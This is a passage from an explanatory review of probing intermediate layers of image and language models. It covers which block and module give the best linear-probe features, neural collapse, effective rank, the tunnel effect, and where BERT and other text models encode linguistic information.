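The study covers 15 models with between 22 million and 7 billion parameters. Three are supervised ViTs, trained on 14 million labelled photographs. Eight are DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, which learn from images without labels, and four are AIMv2 models, which learn by generating image patches and text in sequence. The 18 target datasets include flowers, food, aircraft, satellite images, sketches and microscope images of cells. The models have 340 blocks in total, with 2,720 places to probe. Testing these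 on the 18 datasets and 15 extra test sets of corrupted images takes nearly 90,000 evaluations.

The usual choice, and their baseline, is the residual stream after the last block. For a place m in block ℓ, they define the gain as the difference in test accuracy from that baseline:

g(ℓ, m) = acc(ℓ, m) − acc(last block, residual stream)

They then compute three gains for each model and dataset:

- best layer: the maximum of g(ℓ, residual stream) over all blocks ℓ
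- best module: the maximum of g(last block, m) over all eight places m
- best pair: the maximum of g(ℓ, m) over both

By definition, the best pair of block and module can't do worse than the best block or the best module alone. In the data, choosing the best module inside the last block generally helps more than choosing among the residual streams of different blocks.

The feedforward activation was the best place to probe in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The second normalisation came next with 9.3%, and the residual stream was best in 5.9%. The best block was most often the last one, which suggested a fixed rule of always probing that block's feedforward activation. This rule beat the baseline in 63.7% of the 270 cases and, on average, recovered 41.9% of the gain from the best pair of block and place. Searching every block for the best residual stream recovered only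 31.9%, and searching every block for the best feedforward activation recovered 78.1%.

The rule lowered average accuracy on some models. On the smallest supervised ViT, the average fell from 61.8% to 55.2% because the last block's activations were much worse than those of earlier blocks. The average also fell for three of the four DINOv3 models, including the largest (from 83.9% to 83.1%), so the rule is least reliable on the family with the most pretraining.

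Activations are wider than the residual stream, so a probe has more numbers to work with. To check whether width explains the gains, Odonnat and colleagues also probed the output of W₁, which is just as wide. It did worse than the baseline in all four families. For the large ViT, it scored 64.3%, against 66.0% for the baseline and 68.2% for the activation. Width alone therefore doesn't explain the gains. But W₁ is a linear map, so a linear probe on its output can't separate anything that a linear probe on its input couldn't. A wide nonlinear expansion might still help a linear classifier more or less regardless of what the network has learned.

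The design probably also inflates the gains for the supervised ViTs. To treat all models alike, the study averaged the patch vectors and left out the classification token. A supervised ViT normally predicts from that token alone, so the patch vectors that leave the last block have no effect on its training loss and are an unfairly weak baseline. Consistent with this, the large supervised ViT gained the most on average from the best pair, 4.4 points, compared with 2.4, 1.8 and 1.7 for the large DINOv2, AIMv2 and DINOv3 models.

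### Harder targets and larger gains

Odonnat and colleagues define the transfer difficulty of a dataset as the average error of the baseline probe over all 15 models. Across the 18 datasets, transfer difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the gain from the best pair. But easy datasets are bound to have small gains, because if the baseline is already 99% accurate, probing elsewhere in the network can improve accuracy by at most one point. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for the 2014 pattern than it appears.

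Dividing each gain by the baseline's error corrects for this ceiling. The table does this for some of the datasets, using the results reported for the large DINOv2 model.

| Target dataset | Baseline accuracy | Gain from best pair | Share of errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cifar10 (small photographs) | 99.0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| EuroSAT (land use from satellites) | 97.4 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 91.7 | 1.6 | 19% |
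| DTD (textures) | 81.6 | 1.2 | 7% |
| Sketch (drawings) | 73.9 | 2.8 | 11% |
| Quickdraw (doodles) | 59.6 | 8.4 | 21% |
| RxRx1 (cells under a microscope) | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6% |

The last column shows no clear trend with difficulty. Satellite images have the largest share, and they are easy to classify even though they are unlike ordinary photographs. So the correlation partly reflects how much room the baseline leaves for improvement, and a task's difficulty isn't the same as its distance from the source task.

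Their experiment with corrupted images is more convincing because it keeps the classes and the photographs the same. They trained probes on clean Cifar10 images, then tested them on the same kind of images with noise, blur, snow or altered contrast at three levels of severity. As severity increased, the gain from the best pair grew and the best depth moved towards the input. Averaged over the models, then, the late blocks are more sensitive to corruption than the earlier ones.

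In another experiment, they probed the smallest supervised ViT at every layer before and after fine-tuning it on each of four datasets. Before fine-tuning, the last layer did well on flowers and clean CIFAR-10 images, while intermediate layers were better on images with altered contrast or speckle noise. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer on all four datasets. Alain and Bengio found the same pattern in 2016, and it makes sense here because fine-tuning had turned the target task into a training task. A peak in the middle isn't a fixed property of an architecture, since the same 12 blocks can produce either curve.

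The best pair helped less in model families with more pretraining, counted in image tokens. From least to most pretraining, it removed 15.7% of the baseline's errors in ViT, 12.1% in DINOv2, 10.8% in AIMv2 and 7.6% in DINOv3. This may be because a model that has seen more images has probably seen more that resemble the target. But the four families also differ in architecture, data and training method, and Odonnat and colleagues don't claim that the amount of pretraining causes the difference. Model size had no significant effect within any family.

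### Is the last layer best in ViT and DINOv2?

Published results appear to conflict on where probing accuracy peaks in image models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) probed every layer of five vision transformers on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in ViT, DINOv2, and two models that learn by filling in hidden patches. It peaked at middle depth only in AIM, a predecessor of AIMv2 that predicts patches one after another, as a language model predicts words. The paper concluded that this kind of training produces the peak.

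Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, found that the intermediate layers of ordinary image classifiers often beat the penultimate layer when the frozen networks were tested on out-of-distribution data, meaning images that differ systematically from the training images in background, colour, noise or style. One of their datasets consists of coloured handwritten digits. In the training images, a digit's colour predicts its label better than its shape does, but in the test images colour is uninformative, so a network that relies on it fails.

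They trained probes either on out-of-distribution images or only on in-distribution images, the kind the network had already seen. The table shows how many points the best intermediate layer gained over the penultimate layer when the probes had plenty of out-of-distribution images to train on.

| Test images | ResNet | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured digits | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| Cifar10 with corruption | +6.3 | +1.3 |
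| Cifar100 with corruption | +1.6 | −0.2 |

The gains from using an intermediate layer instead of the last one are large for ResNets and small for ViT. In this experiment, the best layer was chosen on the test images, which favours the intermediate layers, so the ViT results are weak evidence against the last layer.

The effect was much larger when the probes were trained only on in-distribution images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which some combinations of hair colour and gender are rare, the lowest accuracy on any group was 56.0% from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 and 82.0% from the best intermediate layer. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, the figures were 79.4% and 87.1%. Here the layer was chosen on separate validation images.

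The Waterbirds results help to explain what goes wrong at the penultimate layer. With out-of-distribution images to train on, a probe there reached 93.9% on the worst group, and a probe one layer earlier reached 94.0%. With only in-distribution images, the scores were 79.4% and 86.7%. So the penultimate layer did contain what the probe needed, but the in-distribution images led the probe to use the wrong part of it. To test a possible reason, Uselis and Oh measured how far test images lie from training images of the same group at each layer:

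sensitivity = | 1 − d(train, test) / d(train, train) |

where d is the average squared distance between pairs of representations. A value of zero means that the test images are as far from the training images as the training images are from each other. For rare groups, the sensitivity was higher at the penultimate layer than at intermediate ones. One explanation they suggest is that the network memorised its few training examples from these groups, so new examples end up somewhere else.

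The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different target data. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are among the 21,000 that the supervised ViT trained on, so Alain and Bengio's result would predict a curve that rises to the last layer. On the coloured digits, Uselis and Oh also found that the last layer was best for in-distribution images and an earlier one was best for out-of-distribution images. Odonnat and colleagues found both patterns within single models. In their large DINOv2, intermediate layers offer almost no gain over the last layer on Cifar10 but clearly beat it on doodles. The same is true of the large ViT and DINOv3.

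This weakens the conclusion that only sequential prediction produces a peak in the middle. Skean and colleagues' explanation may still account for AIM, which peaks early even on ImageNet. But supervised and self-supervised models also peak early when the target data is far enough from their training data, and the Perception Encoder, trained in yet another way, has its best general features in intermediate layers.

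### The limits of probes

A probe measures what a linear classifier can read from a representation, which may not be what the network uses. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50's own output layer classified 74.9% of the worst group correctly, while the probe trained on out-of-distribution images got 93.9% from the same penultimate layer. A linear classifier could read the type of bird there, but the output layer made poor use of it. Similarly, a high probe score for a property at layer 5 doesn't establish that later layers depend on that property. To find that out, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

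A high score can also come from the probe instead of the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For comparison they made a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The representation can't contain these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them word by word. They define

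selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Accuracy on the real task barely distinguishes the two probes, but the more complex one could have learned almost any labelling.

Selectivity also changed the ranking of layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. So a half-point difference in accuracy between two layers may reflect how easily a probe can memorise from each.

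Other researchers agree that probes need a baseline but dispute the use of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model just memorises each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. This number stayed stable across ten probe settings, but accuracy did not.

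Control tasks don't carry over directly to photographs, because images don't recur the way words do. An untrained copy of the network is a more natural control. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it, and probe error fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers. On an easy task like this, probe results can improve steadily with depth even when the network has learned nothing.

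Layers also differ in width. After pooling, the blocks of ResNet-50 provide 256 features near the input and 2,048 near the output, which probably explains some of the improvement that Alain and Bengio saw. When Uselis and Oh controlled for the number of features, intermediate layers were still better, and nonlinear probes gave similar results.

The last problem is that researchers sometimes use the test images to choose the layer. Odonnat and colleagues choose the best place to probe this way, so they call their three gains "oracle" gains, meaning upper bounds. The large DINOv2 model has 192 places to probe, and the best of them beats the baseline by 1.2 points on the texture dataset. With 1,880 test images, the sampling error on a score of 82% is about 0.9 points. Errors at different places in one network tend to be correlated, which reduces the effect of luck, but a gain of this size is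 still doubtful. Uselis and Oh also used test images to choose the layer for their four ImageNet variants, where the gains were only 0.3 to 2 points.

Choosing the layer on validation images solves this, but it requires labelled images that resemble the test data. Even when Uselis and Oh trained probes only on in-distribution images, they used labelled out-of-distribution images to choose the layer. A fixed rule doesn't need such images, but Odonnat and colleagues chose theirs after seeing results for the same 270 cases on which they evaluated it, so its 63.7% needs confirming on models and datasets that they didn't use to choose the rule.

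## How late layers discard information

Probe sweeps show that the last layers of an image classifier are often a poor source of features for unfamiliar images, but they don't show how the representation changes on the way to those layers. Researchers have studied this change by measuring how tightly the vectors for one class cluster and how many directions the whole set of vectors spreads over.

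### Neural collapse

Practitioners usually keep training a classifier after it stops making mistakes on its training images, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what this extra training does. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and recorded the penultimate representations of the training images at intervals. Four things happened together:

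1. The vectors for images of the same class moved towards their average, the class mean, until almost no variation was left within a class.
2. The class means settled at equal distances from the overall mean, with equal and maximally wide angles between them.
3. The output layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
4. The network's prediction became the class with the nearest mean.

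In *neural collapse* with C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from the overall mean, approaches −1/(C − 1). This corresponds to the widest angle that can separate every pair of C vectors. Three means are 120 degrees apart, ten are about 96 degrees apart, and a thousand are almost at right angles. The means span C − 1 directions, so a fully collapsed classifier for ten classes uses only nine directions of its penultimate layer, even if that layer has 512 features.

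To track the variation within classes, they compute

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance of the images around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The value is the spread within classes relative to the spread between them. It kept falling long after the training error had reached zero.

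Complete collapse would make a penultimate layer useless for some target tasks. If one source class is "dog" and the target task is to tell breeds apart, every dog would have the same vector, and no head could separate a beagle from a poodle. Real networks don't collapse completely, and the measurements of variation come from training images, which the network may have memorised. Papyan and colleagues also trained without *data augmentation* (randomly cropping, flipping or otherwise altering the training images), which makes memorising easier. The extra training mostly helped on the source task. Test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the median change was a gain of 0.35 points, although one network lost 2.7 points on ImageNet.

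In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) looked for neural collapse in earlier layers of a six-layer fully connected network, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Most layers showed some collapse, usually more with depth. Variation within classes fell steadily over the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening towards the output.

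They also classified every training image at each layer by its nearest class mean, and counted how often the result differed from the network's final prediction. For handwritten digits and house numbers, the disagreement reached zero in shallow layers. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reached zero only at the end of the network. (CIFAR-100 was also an exception to the first finding, since the variation within its classes didn't fall noticeably during training.) So a network that is deep for its task may finish sorting the training images well before its last layer.

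### Counting the directions in use

A layer's width says little about how many directions its representations use. Put the vectors for many images into a matrix, one row per image, and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how far the data extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The *effective rank* is the exponential of the entropy of these values after scaling them to add up to one:

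πᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ πᵢ ln πᵢ)

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, explain the quantity by its simplest case: if k directions carry equal shares and the others carry almost nothing, the effective rank is k. Unequal shares give something lower. For the shares (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125), the entropy is

0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 2 × 0.125 ln 8 ≈ 1.213

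and the effective rank is e^1.213, or about 3.36. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the entropy is about 0.168 and the effective rank about 1.18. The second representation is still four-dimensional, but nearly all of its extent lies along one line.

Studies of late layers often use a cruder measure, the *numerical rank*, which counts the singular values above a threshold. A common version uses the covariance matrix and sets the threshold at a thousandth of its largest singular value. For centred data, the singular values of this matrix are proportional to the squares of the σᵢ. This version gives the following results for three spectra.

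| Shares of the singular values | Effective rank | Numerical rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 3.36 | 4 |
| 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 1.54 | 4 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 1 |

The numerical rank falls from 4 to 1 between the last two rows, although their spectra are similar. A sudden drop in numerical rank from one layer to the next can therefore reflect a small change in the shape of the spectrum.

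Low rank is common in late layers and isn't a defect for the source task. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews evidence that representation dimension in convolutional networks rises over the early layers and then falls sharply, and that networks with a lower dimension near the output tend to generalise better. Feature matrices in vision transformers also lose rank with depth.

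### The tunnel hypothesis

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, combined these measurements with probes and proposed that a sufficiently large classifier divides into two parts during training. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, the *tunnel*, compress the resulting representations and make them less useful for out-of-distribution data.

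Masarczyk et al. (2023) trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on 32 × 32 images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10 but several times as many images. They fitted a linear probe at each layer to find where the "tunnel", the later layers that add little to accuracy, begins. They placed its start at the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy, then repeated this with a threshold of 98%.

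| Network | Training task | Start at 95% | Start at 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

Almost two thirds of VGG-19's layers add very little to a probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Over those layers, the numerical rank drops to about the number of classes, each class's cluster tightens, and the clusters move farther apart. This looks like neural collapse spread over a dozen layers. The pattern is less clear in ResNet-34, where the rank stays higher and spikes at layer 29.

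The researchers then took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, which the networks had never seen. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell roughly in step with the rank. For VGG-19, the drop began around layer 7 on every target dataset they tried. The drop was mildest on STL-10, where nine of the ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10.

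One experiment gives an idea of the size of the loss. VGG-19 was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, then on the other five, and new linear classifiers were fitted to recognize the first five. The classifier fitted on the extractor's output reached 74.4% accuracy. The one fitted on the output of the tunnel, which was saved after training on the first five classes and fed by the same extractor, reached 56.1%.

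The number of classes strongly affected where the tunnel began. ResNet-34 reached the 95% threshold at layer 9 when trained on three classes of CINIC-10, at layer 17 on all ten, and at layer 31 on all of CIFAR-100. Neural collapse may explain this, because a task with more classes needs more directions all the way to the output. The number of images seemed to matter less. VGG-19's tunnel started at layer 7 on both CIFAR-10 and the larger CINIC-10, although ResNet-34's starting layer differed by several layers between the two datasets.

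Adding layers lengthened only the tunnel. Fully connected networks of different depths all began to compress at the fourth layer, and VGG-16 and VGG-19 both began at layer 7. Shorter VGGs trained from scratch were about as accurate as the full network, unless they had fewer layers than its extractor.

The tunnel's weights change much less during training than the extractor's, but the network depends on those small changes. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, the network performed much worse, because its output layer had learned to use what the trained tunnel produces. Raghu and colleagues had similarly found, using retinal images, that the size of a weight change was a bad guide to a layer's role. Someone who fits a new head to the extractor can therefore discard the tunnel, but the original network still needs it.

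### Tests with larger images and more classes

All of this evidence came from tiny images and at most 100 classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how far it holds in other settings. They trained 64 networks from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families, 52 of them on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They varied image size (from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224), depth, number of classes and augmentation. For each network, they fitted linear probes on the training task and eight other datasets, 8,604 probes in total.

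They measure a tunnel by the share of out-of-distribution accuracy that survives to the penultimate layer:

r = 100 × (accuracy at the penultimate layer / accuracy at the best layer)

If the penultimate layer is the best one, r is 100 and there is no tunnel. A 17-layer VGG that was trained on 32 × 32 images without augmentation classified 15.0% of a set of flower photographs correctly from its penultimate layer. Its r was 27.7, so the best layer must have reached 15.0 / 0.277, or about 54%. Using features from the penultimate layer, as is customary, would have lost almost three quarters of the best layer's accuracy.

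Harun and colleagues averaged r over the eight datasets and found strong tunnels (r below 80) in 39 of the 64 networks, medium ones (80 to 90) in 13 and weak ones (90 to 95) in 8. In the remaining 4, r was at least 95, which they count as no tunnel. These proportions depend on which networks they chose to train, so the more informative comparisons are between networks that differ mainly in one respect, as in each row of this table.

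| Change | r before | r after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add random crops and flips to the training images | 64.3 | 78.4 |
| Train on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 35.8 | 73.4 |
| Use 11 VGG layers instead of 17 | 69.4 | 89.2 |
| Remove the pooling from the first two stages of VGG | 64.9 | 84.4 |

Their experiments also tested the number of classes separately from the number of images. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, using 100 classes instead of 10 weakened the tunnel a lot. Increasing the images per class from 100 to 700 made much less difference. Larger images helped on average, although the effect on r was small, and small vision transformers without augmentation did worse with larger images.

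Harun and colleagues therefore revised their hypothesis, proposing that the extractor gets longer as the training data become more diverse and takes up the whole network when the data are diverse enough. To check this at a larger scale, they probed eight published backbones trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Three vision transformers trained on unlabelled images had r values between 98 and 100. A supervised vision transformer and two modern convolutional networks (ConvNeXt) were all above 95. The two versions of ResNet-50 were clearly lower, at 86 and 82.

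Diversity can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised ResNet-50 trained on the same classes as the supervised vision transformer, with similarly heavy augmentation, and still had a tunnel. This difference matches Uselis and Oh's results, where intermediate layers did much better than the penultimate layer in ResNets but only slightly better in ViTs. It doesn't separate convolutional networks from transformers in general, since ConvNeXt is convolutional. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so comparing these eight models can't establish the cause.

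Around these averages, r varied widely between target tasks. For the supervised ResNet-50, it was 99.8 on STL-10 and 37.3 on 100 types of aircraft. Even the ViT dropped to 87.3 on aircraft. Some of the other targets are similar to ImageNet. For example, one of the eight datasets consists of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The "no tunnel" result applies only to these eight targets.

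A high r doesn't mean the features are good. A small vision transformer trained on 32 × 32 images had an average r of 95, but its penultimate layer averaged only 32% accuracy on the eight datasets. An 11-layer VGG trained on 224 × 224 images had an r of 86 and averaged 42%. The transformer lost little accuracy in its late layers because its earlier features were less accurate to begin with. For this reason, Harun and colleagues use a separate measure that combines accuracy on the training task and the target task.

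### Why the training task can misplace the boundary

Masarczyk and colleagues locate the start of the tunnel using only accuracy on the training task, although their hypothesis is partly about other data. In a 17-layer VGG that Harun and colleagues trained on small images, the probe for the training task reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14. Accuracy on the other datasets began to fall at layer 9, so layer 14 would have been too late to cut the network for transfer.

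A layer can make the training classes easier to separate by shrinking variation that the training labels ignore. If a target task depends on that variation, probe accuracy on the training task keeps rising while accuracy on the target task falls. A threshold on training-task accuracy detects only where that accuracy levels off, not where target accuracy starts to fall.

The choice of threshold is also arbitrary. In ResNet-34, raising it from 95% to 98% of final accuracy moves the start of the tunnel from layer 20 to layer 29. Masarczyk and colleagues used 95% in their plots for ResNets and 98% for the other networks. The last 5% can matter because, in a network with a final accuracy of 94%, the 95% threshold is at 89.3%. The layers after that point reduce the error rate from 10.7% to 6%, removing more than two fifths of the errors.

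This may explain a disagreement about whether tunnels are specific to a task. In both studies, the researchers trained a network on one set of classes and then on another, saved the extractor and the tunnel each time, and then swapped the tunnels. The table shows accuracy on the first task. Harun and colleagues' results are for 224 × 224 images.

| Network tested on the first task | VGG-19, 5 CIFAR-10 classes per task | ResNet-18, 50 ImageNet classes per task |
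| --- | --- | --- |
| First extractor, first tunnel | 92.0 | 74.4 |
| First extractor, second tunnel | 92.5 | 54.3 |
| Second extractor, first tunnel, after retraining | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| Second extractor alone, after retraining | 74.4 | 52.5 |

In VGG-19 the tunnels are interchangeable, and removing the tunnel helps recover the first task. In ResNet-18 swapping the tunnel lowers accuracy by 20 points, and keeping it helps recover the first task. Harun and colleagues conclude that the tunnel is specific to its task. But they defined the tunnel by the 95% rule, which in ResNet-18 selected only layers 15 to 17. Those layers may still have been extracting features for 50 classes, in which case the experiment mostly shows that the rule put the boundary in the wrong place.

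Harun and colleagues avoid the problem by starting the tunnel at the layer with the best out-of-distribution accuracy. But the boundary then depends on the target dataset, so the same network can have a different tunnel start for each target. Because the best layer's accuracy is a maximum over noisy scores, it is also slightly too high, which lowers r a little.

### Producing compression on purpose

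Part of the reason that compression varies so much between networks is the scale of the output scores that go into softmax. With a *temperature* T, softmax first divides every score by T:

probability of class i = exp(eᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(eₖ/T)

A high temperature flattens the probabilities, which has the same effect as starting with small scores. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, found that networks trained this way compress much more. They explain it in steps:

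1. When the scores are small, every class gets nearly the same probability, and the network can only reduce its loss by making the scores larger.
2. The scores grow fastest when the leading singular directions of successive layers line up, because the largest singular values then multiply from layer to layer.
3. Only a few directions line up, so they grow far faster than the others and the rank of the representations falls.
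4. The gradient for a layer's weights can't have a higher rank than the layer's input, so the updates become low-rank too, and the network has difficulty recovering the lost directions.

They tested this on networks up to ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet. The normal version had a numerical rank of 947 at its output scores, close to the 999 that neural collapse predicts for 1,000 classes. On out-of-distribution data, its last layer lost only 5% of the best layer's accuracy. With small initial scores, the rank was 128 and the accuracy loss was 22%. On ImageNet-100, the same change reduced ResNet-50's rank from 99 to 27 and increased the accuracy loss from 5% to 50%. The reduced ranks are far below what neural collapse predicts, so the compression goes further than neural collapse. It also appears early in training, well before the training error reaches zero.

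The same study helps explain why VGG has such long tunnels. VGG-19's architecture gives it smaller starting scores than a ResNet. After training on CIFAR-10 without any change of temperature, it was already compressed and lost 64% on out-of-distribution data. Raising the temperature made little further difference.

It provides another example of the threshold problem. In a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, no layer before the last came within 1% of the last layer's accuracy on the training task, so by that test the network had no tunnel. Yet the last layer's out-of-distribution accuracy was 29% lower than the best layer's.

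Compression can be useful, though, because it makes unfamiliar images easier to detect. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, raising the temperature increased the AUC for detecting CIFAR-10 images from 62% to 76%. A compressed penultimate layer might therefore help a system that has to reject unfamiliar inputs, but a system that has to classify them would do better without one.

*Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) combines neural collapse and the tunnel effect in a method that simplifies a network's architecture while it trains. The evidence for compression is less direct in the largest pretrained models. Odonnat and colleagues point out that most work on collapse and tunnels has studied networks trained for a single task. They find that the best layer for probing is earlier when the target data are further from the pretraining data, which fits the tunnel hypothesis, although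 something other than compression could produce the same pattern.

### What the labels add

Effective rank needs no labels, so it is easy to compute at every depth. For the same reason, it can't be used to identify the best layer for a particular task. Labeling a set of flower photographs by species or by whether the sun was shining doesn't change their representations or effective rank, but a probe's accuracy may be very different for the two sets of labels.

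Rank alone doesn't determine how well features transfer. Low-rank features can still transfer well if the few remaining directions are useful for the target task. The tunnel hurt transfer least on STL-10, which shares most of its classes with CIFAR-10. Random noise has high rank because it spreads evenly over every direction, but it contains no information about the labels.

Low rank doesn't prove that the network has erased information. In the spectrum with an effective rank of 1.18, three small directions remain, and a probe could use them with large enough weights. Batra and colleagues note that large weights also amplify noise, which makes those directions harder to use when the training set is small. This fits Uselis and Oh's results on Waterbirds, where the penultimate layer kept information but made it difficult to use.

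The geometry of a layer's features can still help in choosing which layer to use. Batra and colleagues tested effective rank as a way to choose layers in text models without using labels. The layer with the highest effective rank beat the last layer by 0.45 points on average, compared with 3.00 points for the best possible choice of layer.

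## Probing every layer of language models

Researchers who probe an image classifier can start with the classes it trained on. Language models learn to predict words, so researchers have to choose something else to probe for, such as the grammatical role of a word or the topic of a message. The best layer depends on that choice, the pooling method, and the model's training.

### The order of linguistic features in BERT

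Older language software worked in stages, typically labelling parts of speech first, then grammatical structure, then names, then who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT follows the same order, using eight labelling tasks and keeping BERT's weights frozen. The probe receives only the vectors of the words it has to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence must come from BERT.

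They didn't rely on one probe per layer, because the evidence for a label may be spread over several layers and later layers may discard it. Instead, the probe for layer l reads a learned weighted average of layer l and all earlier layers, down to layer 0, which holds the word vectors before any attention. The gain from adding layer l is

Δ(l) = score(l) − score(l − 1)

and the *expected layer* is the average depth at which the gains arrive:

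expected layer = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l), for l from 1 to the last layer

Suppose the scores at layers 0 to 3 are 70, 80, 84 and 86. The gains are 10, 4 and 2, so the expected layer is (10 + 8 + 6)/16 = 1.5.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, information about parts of speech appeared earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was much the same in the 12-layer version, with each task at about the same relative depth. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network. Names fitted the sequence less well, since many could be identified using only the first layer and the rest needed varying numbers of additional layers.

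The order holds on average but not for every sentence. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked" Toronto in the playoffs, the probes first labelled Toronto as a city. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after they had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, showed that the average order also depends on which examples are in the probing data. Labels that involve widely separated words tend to need later layers, and some tasks have more of these than others. They grouped the examples by *context length*, the distance between the first and last token that a label involves. In every group, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than names. But if all the dependencies span nine tokens or more and all the names span three to five, the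 dependencies appear to come later. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

Changing the mix of context lengths in the probing data can produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks, so the finer ordering depends partly on the dataset. The data still rule out most of the 5,040 possible rankings, and the seven tasks didn't include parts of speech, which Tenney and colleagues found earliest in the network.

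The expected layer shows where information becomes readable, which isn't necessarily the best layer to take features from. A cumulative probe can always use earlier layers, so its score barely changes when a later one discards information. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, compared layers more directly by fitting linear probes to single layers of six language models on 17 tasks. In the two versions of ELMo with recurrent layers, which read a sentence one word at a time, the first recurrent layer was consistently the most transferable. In the original ELMo, average performance across the target tasks was 64.4 for the word vectors, 79.1 for the first recurrent layer and 77.7 for the second. The drop at the second recurrent layer may partly reflect how easily a probe can memorise words from the first, as Hewitt and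 Liang found for parts of speech.

In transformers, the best layer to probe varied by task and was usually near the middle. In image classifiers, by contrast, Alain and Bengio saw probe accuracy rise steadily towards the output.

### Middle layers on 32 text tasks

These early probes mostly labelled individual words. Practical systems more often need one vector for a whole text, to sort messages by topic, group similar documents or find duplicate questions. Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 such tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. The models included BERT, the left-to-right transformers Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, a *state-space model*, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains from 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle.

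An earlier study by the same group gives averages for three models. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, report these scores:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Gain | Tasks where another layer beats the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM2Vec 8B (Llama 3 adapted for text vectors) | 64.7% | 66.8% | 2.1 | 100% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% | 3.5 | 96.6% |
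| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% | 4.0 | 100% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Pythia 410M has 24 layers, so if they were all equally good and differed only by noise, a layer other than the last would still score best on about 96% of tasks. The size of the gain matters more, as does the fact that the average over all 32 tasks also peaks before the last layer, since averaging removes much of the noise.

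### Does compression explain the middle layers?

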